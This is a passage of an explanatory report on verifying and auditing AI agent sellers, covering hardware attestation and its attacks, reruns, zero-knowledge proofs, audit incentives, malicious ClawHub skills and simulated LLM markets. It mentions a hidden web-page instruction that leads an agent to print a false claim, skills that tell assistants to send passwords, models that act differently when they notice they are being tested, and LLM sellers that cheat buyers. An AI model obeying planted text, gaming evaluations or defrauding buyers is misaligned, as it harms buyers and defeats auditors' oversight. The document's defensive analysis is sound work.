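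The marketplace can make this harder by choosing the model at random after the seller has submitted the work. It can also have the evaluator check randomly chosen claims against their sources, a check the seller can't rehearse. If a fifth of a dossier's claims are invented, ten random checks will include at least one of them 89% of the time. The evaluator still has to recognise that the source doesn't support the claim, but that is easier than judging the whole dossier.

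## Verifying which software did the work

Judging whether a dossier is good is hard, but checking which program wrote it can be easier. That check would expose a seller that advertises a strong model and runs a cheap one. In the dossier example, this substitution is the main source of the 55 cents that sloppy work earns.

A buyer may want proof that the seller ran the advertised model and surrounding code, that the program received the buyer's actual request, and that nobody altered the answer afterwards. The surrounding code matters because if it stops a strong model after one web search, the dossier can be as thin as a weak model's.

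Verifying the software doesn't show that the work is good, because the right model can run the right code on the right input and still cite a source that doesn't exist.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor seals off from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each seal off a whole virtual machine. Remote attestation lets a distant buyer check what is running inside. For a dossier, it could work like this:

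1. The seller publishes its agent's code. Anyone can build the program from it and compute a measurement, which is a hash of the software.
2. The seller starts the agent in a TEE. The hardware measures what it actually loads and keeps the result where the seller can't edit it.
3. The buyer sends a random number that it has never used before, so the seller can't answer with an old report.
4. The agent creates a new signing key inside the TEE and requests a quote. This is a report, signed by the hardware, that contains the measurement, the buyer's number and a fingerprint of the new key.
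5. The buyer checks that the signature traces back to Intel or AMD, that the number is its own, and that the measurement matches the published build.
6. The buyer sends its request over a connection tied to that key, and accepts only a dossier that the key has signed.

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, often load after launch, so the measurement in step 2 may not cover them. In that case, the published code has to hash the weights itself and stop if the hash doesn't match the expected value.

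Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which must supply their own evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a buyer can check an Intel quote together with a report from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the whole chain passes.

Checking a quote takes little time. Timings in Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) imply about 14 milliseconds for an Intel quote on the buyer's own machine and 120 milliseconds through Microsoft's online service. The model itself also loses little speed. According to the summary in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), heavy computation on Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs, ran at close to normal speed, but moving data in and out of the GPU was slower.

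A seller that rents a closed model can't load the model into its own TEE. The seller can use attested code to show that it sent the request to the model company's official address, but the buyer still has to trust the company about which model answered.

### Whom the buyer still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the seller's word with trust in several other parties:

- Intel or AMD, which must design the processor and its firmware correctly and protect the keys behind the signatures.
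- Nvidia, if the model runs on its GPUs.
- Whoever has physical access to the server. *PAL\*M* (2026), an attestation scheme for large models, excludes attacks such as tapping the memory or swapping the GPU.
- Whoever read the code and built the program. A matching hash proves little if the published code has a back door. If the seller keeps its code secret, an outside examiner has to read it and vouch for the hash.
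- The company that checks the quote, if the buyer doesn't do this itself.
- The host's operator, if the model needs several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* found that a customer can't yet attest the software and routing tables that connect the GPUs on Nvidia's B300 system.

A valid quote doesn't guarantee that the client is connected to the server that produced it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a quote to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but sends its data to a malicious one. Sakurai argues that with stronger designs the attacker would also have to steal a private key, which should require physical access, but researchers have shown that physical access can be enough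 to steal one.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data from the company that runs the server. In an agent marketplace, the seller has a reason to cheat and may own the server, which would give them physical access to the hardware.

In 2025, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that extracted sensitive data from protected servers using a module costing less than 50 euros, but it worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published the same year, worked on the newer DDR5 memory with less than $1,000 of equipment and recovered signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid quote for software that never ran in a TEE. The TEE.fail researchers also ran GPU work outside the protected area while passing Nvidia's attestation.

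The DDRop attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts, not counting labour. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server and control of its main software. On Intel TDX, the researchers got a virtual machine with a back door to pass attestation as a trusted one, even in the stronger of TDX's two protection modes. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls it the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read data. At 55 cents per sloppy dossier, a seller that already had a suitable server would recover the cost of the parts after 290 jobs.

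Other attacks in 2026 needed no extra hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracted the root secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive their signing keys. *Mior* let whoever controls the host software forge valid AMD attestation reports. *SKYFALL* leaked data from AMD's protected virtual machines, which threatens the buyer's privacy more than the proof of what ran.

The vendors first responded to the physical attacks by saying that their products don't cover them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirmed that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations. This position is defensible for a server in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't address sellers who keep their servers at home.

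Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes checking who manages the machine. Ordinary attestation shows what code is running but not where. With Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique ID of each processor it manages, and the buyer matches that ID to the attestation quote, which adds about 5 milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar owner's certificate for its chips, and AMD offers cloud companies a key that ties a quote to them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, and adds entries by majority vote after checks that can include an in-person visit.

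An agent marketplace could therefore accept quotes only from machines that a known cloud company vouches for. Sellers who rent these machines also have no access to the host software that the 2026 software attacks exploit. But sellers with their own hardware could no longer compete on equal terms, and buyers would have to trust the cloud company's staff.

### Running the job again

Buyers can avoid relying on special hardware by having other parties repeat the computation. If the results differ, a referee can narrow the dispute to a single step, as in AgentChain's challenges.

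Suppose a model's run consists of 1,000 operations. The seller and a checker each store a hash of the result after every operation, and their final hashes disagree. The referee compares their hashes at operation 500. If those match, the disagreement began later, so the referee checks operation 750 next. If they differ, it checks operation 250. After about ten comparisons, the referee finds an operation where both parties had the same input but reported different outputs. It then runs only that operation to find out who was wrong. *Verde* (2025) applies this method to both the training and the use of language models.

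A single honest checker can expose a false result, but only by repeating the whole job, so checking every job would roughly double the computing bill. Checking one job in 20 at random adds about 5%, but sellers then have to put up a larger stake. With a 5% chance of being caught and 30 cents of future profit to lose, a seller of 80-cent dossiers needs a stake of more than $10.70.

The checker also needs the model, the buyer's request and the seller's prompts. This rules out closed models and exposes the seller's trade secrets. If the agent searched the web, the seller also has to save everything it read, because pages change, and a rerun can't show that the saved pages are genuine.

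Honest reruns can disagree because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a network's exact behaviour therefore depends on the order of all its operations. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

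GPUs split additions among many parallel units, and different chips may combine the results in different orders. Because of rounding, the order can change the sum, usually by a tiny amount. But if a model is almost evenly split between two next words, that difference can change which word it picks, and the text that follows can then differ too. Two honest parties could therefore produce different dossiers, and a referee that compares hashes would penalise one of them.

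*Verde* uses versions of the operations that always add in the same order, so honest runs match exactly even on different hardware. *TAO* (2025) uses ordinary operations and allows a margin of error for each type. Once a dispute has been narrowed to one operation, the referee checks whether the result falls within a mathematical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes using the range of errors seen in practice. Allowing a margin avoids the need for special operations, but a cheat can make any change small enough to fit within it without being caught.

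### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets a seller show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private data. The seller publishes a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer. The buyer doesn't need a TEE or a second copy of the model.

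Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the buyer verify such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the buyer sends a random challenge and the seller answers with a small formula, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false total would almost certainly produce an inconsistent answer. For steps that aren't simple sums, the seller proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct ones.

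Producing the proof is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems calculate with numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the model. They collected these speeds, which come from different hardware and settings and so give only a rough comparison (a token is a word or part of a word):

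| System | Model | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute | Server processor |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 200 tokens a minute | Server processor |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

Attestable's speed would make proofs practical for some agent jobs. Proving a 16,000-token sequence would take about five minutes and cost about 25 cents if the GPU rents for $3 an hour. That is still a lot for an 80-cent dossier, and an agent that reads dozens of web pages would need a much longer sequence. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable had not disclosed its proof system by 12 August. Until it does, buyers can't assess how hard its proofs are to forge.

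Lighter methods are faster but less certain. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own protocol committed to the same model's whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then revealed only the values along one path through the network. The buyer can check those values in 12 milliseconds, but the check could miss a shortcut taken elsewhere in the network.

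A seller can cheat even when it provides a full proof. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the seller keeps a large model's structure and parameter count but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the seller did run the committed model. Buyers can prevent this with a public model by checking that the commitment matches the published weights, but with a secret model they would have to test how well it works.

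### Testing for a cheaper model from the outside

Statistical tests look for signs of model substitution in the text a seller returns, so they don't require the seller's cooperation. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for sellers who use the advertised model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

The tester needs its own copy of the advertised model. For each word or part of a word in an answer, it calculates −log *q*, a measure of how surprising that choice was, where *q* is the probability the model gave it. It sums these values, subtracts the total expected from the advertised model, and divides by the standard deviation. Answers the model could easily have written score near zero, and answers from another model tend to score higher.

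Honest sellers can also produce unusual text, for example by using a different temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. *API-TAIL* therefore finds the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the seller if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

Testing a seller takes 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in fees, and uses two to eight minutes of GPU time. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a seller replaced 10% of answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, with a median of 99%.

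The substitutes that the test missed were closely related to the advertised model. In one set-up with ordinary user requests, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. The test never detected it at a 10% substitution rate, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. Compressed copies are also hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three tests on models whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits to save money. None could reliably detect the compressed versions of Gemma and Mistral.

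A marketplace shouldn't slash a stake because of one failed test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers substitute models, and the test catches nearly all of them but also flags 5% of honest sellers. It would flag about 50 cheats and 48 honest sellers. Repeating the test would clear most of the honest sellers if the false alarms were random, but it would keep flagging any whose unusual settings trigger it every time.

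These tests were also designed for services that return a model's text directly. A dossier agent may combine several models and edit their output, so an unusual passage doesn't prove that the seller used the wrong model. The tests are more useful for checking the supplier of the agent's models.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The published code ran on genuine hardware | Suitable servers and a small slowdown | Somebody with access to the server may forge the quote |
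| Running the job again | The stated model gives this answer to this input | A second run for each job checked | Checkers need the model, prompts and saved web pages |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this answer | Minutes of computing for large models | Long jobs are expensive, and a secret model may be a weak one |
| Statistical test | The answers look like the stated model's | About 200 requests per test | Misses close relatives and sometimes flags honest sellers |

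### When the right software gives the wrong answer

Suppose a dossier agent passes every check in its quote. It asks an outside data service how many people hold a token, and the service returns 90,000 instead of 9,000. It then reads the token's website, which contains a hidden instruction for AI readers to report that experts have found the project's code safe. The agent puts both claims in the dossier.

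The attestation quote is still valid, because the published code and model did run without interference. Rerunning the job with the same saved pages would reproduce both errors, and a zero-knowledge proof would certify that the model produced them. Attestation could still help in a dispute if the attested code signs a log of everything its tools returned. The log would show that the false number came from the data service, not the seller.

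A developer noted on the discussion thread for the Ethereum proposal ERC-8004 that when an agent spends money, a correct computation doesn't show that the agent had permission to act on the result. OmniClaw, a payment tool whose developer posted on the same thread, puts spending limits and approved recipients in a separate program that the agent can't bypass. For purchases, attesting that small program may be more useful than attesting the model, because a rule against paying more than $5 still applies even if the model has read hostile text.

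### Use in agent marketplaces

At least one mass-market product already uses attestation, since SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among the systems affected by the connection attack. Agent marketplaces have made less progress. ERC-8004's validation registry is meant to hold attestation results, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy.

AgentChain's developers have connected their dispute process to that registry's interface on a test network. Their program records 100 if the seller's computation is upheld and 0 if it isn't. Congestion on the blockchain can extend the 24-hour challenge period to 48 hours, which may be acceptable for an expensive computation but is slow for an 80-cent dossier. Another developer on the thread mentions Phala and Oasis ROFL as providers of TEE attestation for agents, but gives no example of a buyer checking an attestation quote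 before paying.

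## Auditing and certifying sellers

A valid attestation shows which program wrote a dossier, but somebody still has to examine that program, test its work and look into the company behind it. Few buyers would do this for an 80-cent purchase. An auditor can do it once for all the seller's customers, and the seller can then show them a certificate.

### What an audit involves

An audit of a dossier agent would first specify which agent it covers and that agent's model, prompts, tools and permissions. The auditor then needs the agent's logs to check whether the agent opened the sources it cites. Without the logs, the auditor can only order dossiers and read them.

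The auditor runs test jobs and reviews how the operator manages the agent, including who can change it and what happens after a complaint. The auditor then writes a report on what it tested and found. The certificate needs an expiry date, and the auditor should repeat the relevant tests whenever the seller changes something important.

AIUC-1 is a certificate of this kind from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, lists all the requirements. Many apply to the operator, which must, for example, have a plan for when made-up output costs a customer a lot of money. Others apply to the agent, which outside experts must test at least every three months for made-up claims, unsafe use of tools, and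 harmful or off-topic answers.

Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes the process from an audit firm's perspective. The firm and the seller agree on the scope, the firm reviews the seller's evidence, the agent undergoes technical tests, and the firm sends its report to AIUC. Sensiba says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make it misbehave).

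AIUC advises banks to check records of what an agent did, such as the pages it retrieved and the tools it called. It warns against relying on the model's account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. It also recommends a new assessment after changes such as a new model, prompt, tool, permission or type of customer. Usually only the affected parts need retesting.

AIUC-1 requires sellers to decide which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in test performance as one example. An agent whose success rate fell from 99% to 95% would stay within that limit, even though it would fail five times as often.

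### Who runs and pays for AIUC-1

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard and accredit auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the agent and the auditor | The seller |
| Review the evidence and write the report | The auditor |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Pay | The seller |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC also sells insurance that certified companies can buy, and its founders argue that this gives them a reason to be strict. Zeltser also notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a seller could get one product certified and let customers assume the certificate covers another.

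Schellman, the first accredited auditor, explains that AIUC helps the seller fix any gaps before testing the agent. AIUC therefore helps sellers prepare for tests that it also sets and grades. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor that gives no advice. But sellers can switch auditors the next year, which gives any audit firm a reason not to be too demanding. Because AIUC runs the technical tests, they are at least not run by a firm that the seller picked.

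AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should inform a buyer's judgment, not replace it. It also warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could give many buyers the same false confidence.

### How many test jobs are enough

Suppose an auditor orders *n* dossiers and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the agent failed on 1% of jobs, the chance of this result would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So 299 clean jobs are enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the failure rate being ruled out gives approximately the number of clean jobs needed.

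| Failure rate to rule out | Clean jobs needed | Cost at $0.80 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $23 |
| 5% | 59 | $47 |
| 1% | 299 | $239 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $2,396 |

Someone also has to check the dossiers. Checking 299 of them adds about $60 if an AI model does it at 20 cents each, or about $300 to $1,200 if a person does it at $1 to $4 each. The AI check may not save money overall, because if it detects only half of the bad dossiers, the auditor needs 598 clean results to support the same conclusion.

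Good sellers will often fail such a strict test. An agent that fails one job in 200 has only a 22% chance of completing 299 jobs without a failure, and one that fails one in 1,000 has a 74% chance. The auditor could allow one failure, but would then need 473 jobs to reach the same confidence.

Letting sellers retake a test weakens it. An agent that fails on 1% of jobs might have a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but it would then have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A seller could get the same advantage by hiring ten auditors and publishing only a favourable report, so a certifier should require sellers to register every audit before it starts.

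The jobs also have to be independent and typical of what customers order. Asking for 299 dossiers on the same well-known token reveals little about how the agent handles an obscure one.

AIUC-1 specifies how often outside experts must test an agent, but sets no minimum number of jobs and no pass mark. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the tests cover more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios. That is far more than 299, but attacks are not a random sample of customers' jobs, so an agent could resist all of them and still invent sources in ordinary dossiers.

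A low failure rate is also less reassuring when someone is attacking the agent. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries it 299 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When the seller recognises the test

The calculation assumes that the agent treats test jobs like any others. Current models often detect signs that they are being tested, and can behave differently when they do. The principal can also cheat by having its software recognise the auditor's account and send jobs from that account to a better model.

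If the seller recognises 90% of the test jobs, only about 30 of the 299 provide evidence about its ordinary work. Thirty clean jobs can rule out a failure rate of 10%, but not 5%. If the seller recognises all the test jobs, the audit shows only that it can do good work when it knows it is being tested.

Sellers will find it harder to recognize an auditor that uses ordinary accounts, pays the normal price and copies the kinds of request that customers send. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes a similar approach by the website-safety company SiteAdvisor. The company gave a different email address to every web form it found, then counted the messages that arrived at each address. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

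Disguised purchases are most useful when combined with announced tests. Suppose a seller passes 299 announced tests but fails 6 of 59 disguised purchases. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of at least six failures in 59 jobs would be less than one in 30,000. The seller is probably treating the auditor better than its customers, though the auditor should first check that the two sets of jobs were equally hard.

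An auditor posing as a customer will find it difficult to stay disguised on a public blockchain, because a seller can trace new accounts to a shared funder, as Xiong and colleagues did to find suspected fake raters. The auditor could instead ask real customers for copies of their finished dossiers. The seller can't recognise these as tests because they came from ordinary jobs, but some customers will want to keep their research private. Neither method lets the auditor see the agent's code or logs, so the auditor still needs the seller's cooperation to inspect those.

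### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor may also have a reason to overlook what it finds. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit each year. The factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

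The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat visits more closely earned more.

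Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Unannounced checks at the same factories found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better firms.

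The factories changed too. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Gujarat already had strict-sounding rules for auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. Accrediting auditors, as AIUC does, may therefore achieve little if sellers still choose and pay them.

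An agent marketplace could copy the new system by collecting a fee from every seller that wants a certificate, assigning an auditor at random and paying the auditor a fixed rate. A second auditor could then use disguised accounts to repeat a fifth of the test jobs. For a 299-job audit, that means about 60 more dossiers, which would cost $48 plus the expense of checking them. The marketplace would also have to avoid being lenient itself, since it earns commission from the sellers it certifies.

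Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say whether random assignment would have worked alone. They expect the changes to depend on each other. For example, repeat visits help less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win customers.

Agents also differ from factories in ways that could weaken the result. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a dossier is thorough, whereas two laboratories can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. Paying auditors to agree could bring back the problems of paying jurors to vote with the majority. The regulator in Gujarat could also cut off a factory's electricity, and a factory can't move quickly. A marketplace can only remove an agent, and the agent's principal may return under another name.

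### When the worst sellers buy the certificate

A weak certificate can attract the sellers who most need one. Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites, comparing those that had a TRUSTe privacy seal, which cost up to $7,999 a year, with those that didn't. He judged which sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on.

| Websites | Total | Untrustworthy |
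|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine charged similar fees but examined applicants more closely. Its members were less likely than average to be untrustworthy, but only three of them were, so this could be chance.

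Edelman explains that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Suppose 30 of the 60 careful dossier sellers and 10 of the 40 sloppy ones in the earlier market get certified. A certified seller then has a 75% chance of being careful, compared with 50% for an uncertified one. If the certificate is easy to get and 15 careful and 20 sloppy sellers buy it, the chance is 43% with a certificate and 69% without. Sloppy sellers can also afford to pay more for it, because they earn an extra 55 cents on each sale.

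TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. Edelman found that none of its 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The trend is approximate because he judged the members from earlier years by their recent behaviour. It fits his theory that a certifier starts with respectable members, and less trustworthy ones then join to benefit from the early members' reputation.

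TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and that it had not found that any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices.

TRUSTe settled a complaint by the US consumer regulator alleging that it had also skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). An agent marketplace could prevent this by making certificates expire automatically unless the auditor files a new report.

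TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor disagreed partly because they checked different things. TRUSTe checked privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and unwanted software, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Buyers could also assume that an agent certificate covers more than it does. AIUC-1 covers data leaks, hostile prompts and made-up claims, but none of those tests measures whether a dossier is worth 80 cents.

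Edelman's comparison also can't show that buying a seal made any site behave worse, and it describes websites from twenty years ago. AIUC-1's customers are mostly businesses whose security staff can ask for the full report. In an open agent marketplace, the buyer is more likely to be a program that sees only whether a seller has a certificate, so its position is closer to that of TRUSTe's consumers.

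BBBOnLine's stricter programme had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new members. Automated testing should make it easier to examine large numbers of agents, but people will still need time to review the companies behind them.

### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

ClawHub shows what can happen when a marketplace lists software before anyone has examined it thoroughly. It is a community marketplace of "skills", or add-ons, for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early 2026 Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, examined all 2,857 skills then available with the help of an OpenClaw agent and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these told users to install a fake "prerequisite" that could steal data from Apple computers.

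By 16 February, Koi (2026) had found 824 malicious skills, some of them posing as security scanners. The marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, and the malicious share had fallen below 8%, though Koi may have missed some of the newer malicious skills. Unit 42, a security research group, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks.

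Unit 42 explains that an installed skill can use all of the assistant's powers, including its files, passwords and logged-in accounts. A hired agent is less dangerous in this respect because it runs on the seller's computers and can do harm only through the work it delivers. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many seller agents are malicious. But sellers may install skills too, so an audit has to cover an agent's add-ons. AIUC-1 lists scanning add-ons for hidden instructions as an optional measure.

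ClawHub responded by adding VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a way for users to report skills, according to OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*. It is unclear how well the scans work, because the count of malicious skills found excludes any that went undetected. A scanner that caught 90% of the 824 known malicious skills would still leave 82 for users to install.

Scanners are likely to miss some malicious skills. The main campaign kept its malware outside the skills. SC Media describes instructions that sent Windows users to another site for a password-protected archive, which a scanner can't open without the password. Mac users had to run a short script that fetched the rest of the malware from elsewhere. An attacker can also leave the remote file harmless until the skill has passed its scan. Other attacks need no malware, because a skill can contain plain-English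 instructions for the assistant to send a password to a stranger.

ClawHub could measure its scanner's accuracy by submitting harmless imitations of known attacks and counting how many get through. If it submitted 299 varied examples and the scanner caught them all, it could be 95% confident that the scanner catches at least 99% of similar attacks. It would need to repeat the test as attackers changed their methods. It would also need to submit clean skills, since a scanner that blocked everything would catch every attack.

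## Testing the rules on AI buyers and sellers

A marketplace can also test its other rules, as ClawHub could test its scanner. Because the traders are programs, an operator can run a simulated market with the models its customers use and see which ones cheat before anyone loses real money.

### How to try a rule before launch

The operator sets up a small test market in which it knows the quality of everything on sale but the buyers don't. It gives each agent a role, some money and a prompt, and lets them trade for several rounds. Then it changes one rule, for example by requiring a stake, runs the market again and compares what buyers and sellers earned. It should also calculate how well buyers would do by choosing at random. If the buyer agents do no better than that, the ratings and descriptions aren't helping them.

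A run counts as one observation, however many trades it contains, because one early trick can affect every later trade. If a new rule makes no difference, three runs with the rule will still all beat three runs without it by luck once in 20. With five runs of each, the chance is one in 252.

### Expert services

Buyers of medical treatment, car repairs or research dossiers often can't tell how much work the job needed. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for such services, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers.

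Each buyer has either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller $2 and fixes small problems. A thorough one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. Solving the problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market is worth $1.60.

With no rules, a seller can give the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one. Sellers with no stated objective always planned to do this, and asked $8 on average. A buyer who accepted would have lost $3 on average (0.5 × $10 − $8 = −$3). No buyer accepted in any of the 50 single-round markets.

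Erlei and Meub then tried two rules:

- **Liability** obliges the seller to solve the problem. Sellers still charged $8 for everything, but buyers now made $2, which beats staying out, and all of them took part.
- **Verifiability** means that the seller can charge only for the treatment it gave. Sellers with no stated objective asked $4 for the cheap treatment and mostly planned to give it to everyone. All the buyers accepted, although this left them with $1 on average, less than they would have had by staying out.

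Liability works so well here because the simulation always knows whether the seller solved the problem, which a real evaluator often wouldn't.

Erlei and Meub also ran markets of 16 rounds, without liability. Prices fell and most buyers entered within a few rounds, but sellers kept cheating unless their prompts told them to care about buyers. In half of these markets, buyers could recognise sellers they had used before. This form of reputation raised total income from $234 to $322 when sellers had no stated objective. When the prompt told sellers to maximise their own payoff, reputation cut total income from about $15 a round to $9.75. Buyers' combined earnings fell from $160 to $55, below the $102 they could have earned by staying out of the market.

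These results provide little evidence about public ratings. Each buyer saw only its own history, so a seller could cheat one buyer without the other three finding out. The buyers also seem to have looked mainly at prices, and they went back to dishonest sellers that were cheap enough.

Prompting sellers to care about fairness or everyone's total payoff removed most of the fraud. But sellers who maximised the total payoff lost about $60 between them over the 16 rounds, so few principals would choose that prompt.

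### Ratings with and without a staked warranty

With a staked warranty, a seller deposits money behind a specific claim and loses it to the buyer if the claim is false. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, compared a market with only ratings to one with ratings and an optional warranty. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds, and each market simulation ran five times.

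A good product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller can also advertise a poor product as good and charge $8. The warranty on a good product is $8, and a buyer pays $1 to challenge it.

| Sale | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Good product, described honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Poor product, described honestly | $1 | $1 |
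| Poor product sold as good | $6 | −$4 |
| Poor product sold as good, after a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false warranty with probability *p*, a seller who lies earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. That is less than the $4 from an honest sale when *p* is above 1/4.

The market did better with warranties:

| Average per run | Ratings alone | Ratings and warranty |
|---|---|---|
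| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

However, the comparison is unfair to ratings. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer at fixed prices, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller that calculated its best strategy would therefore have cheated every time. It could have cheated even in the second market, by leaving the warranty off. With ratings alone, only 13% of sales were dishonest, so these sellers were more honest than models of staking would predict.

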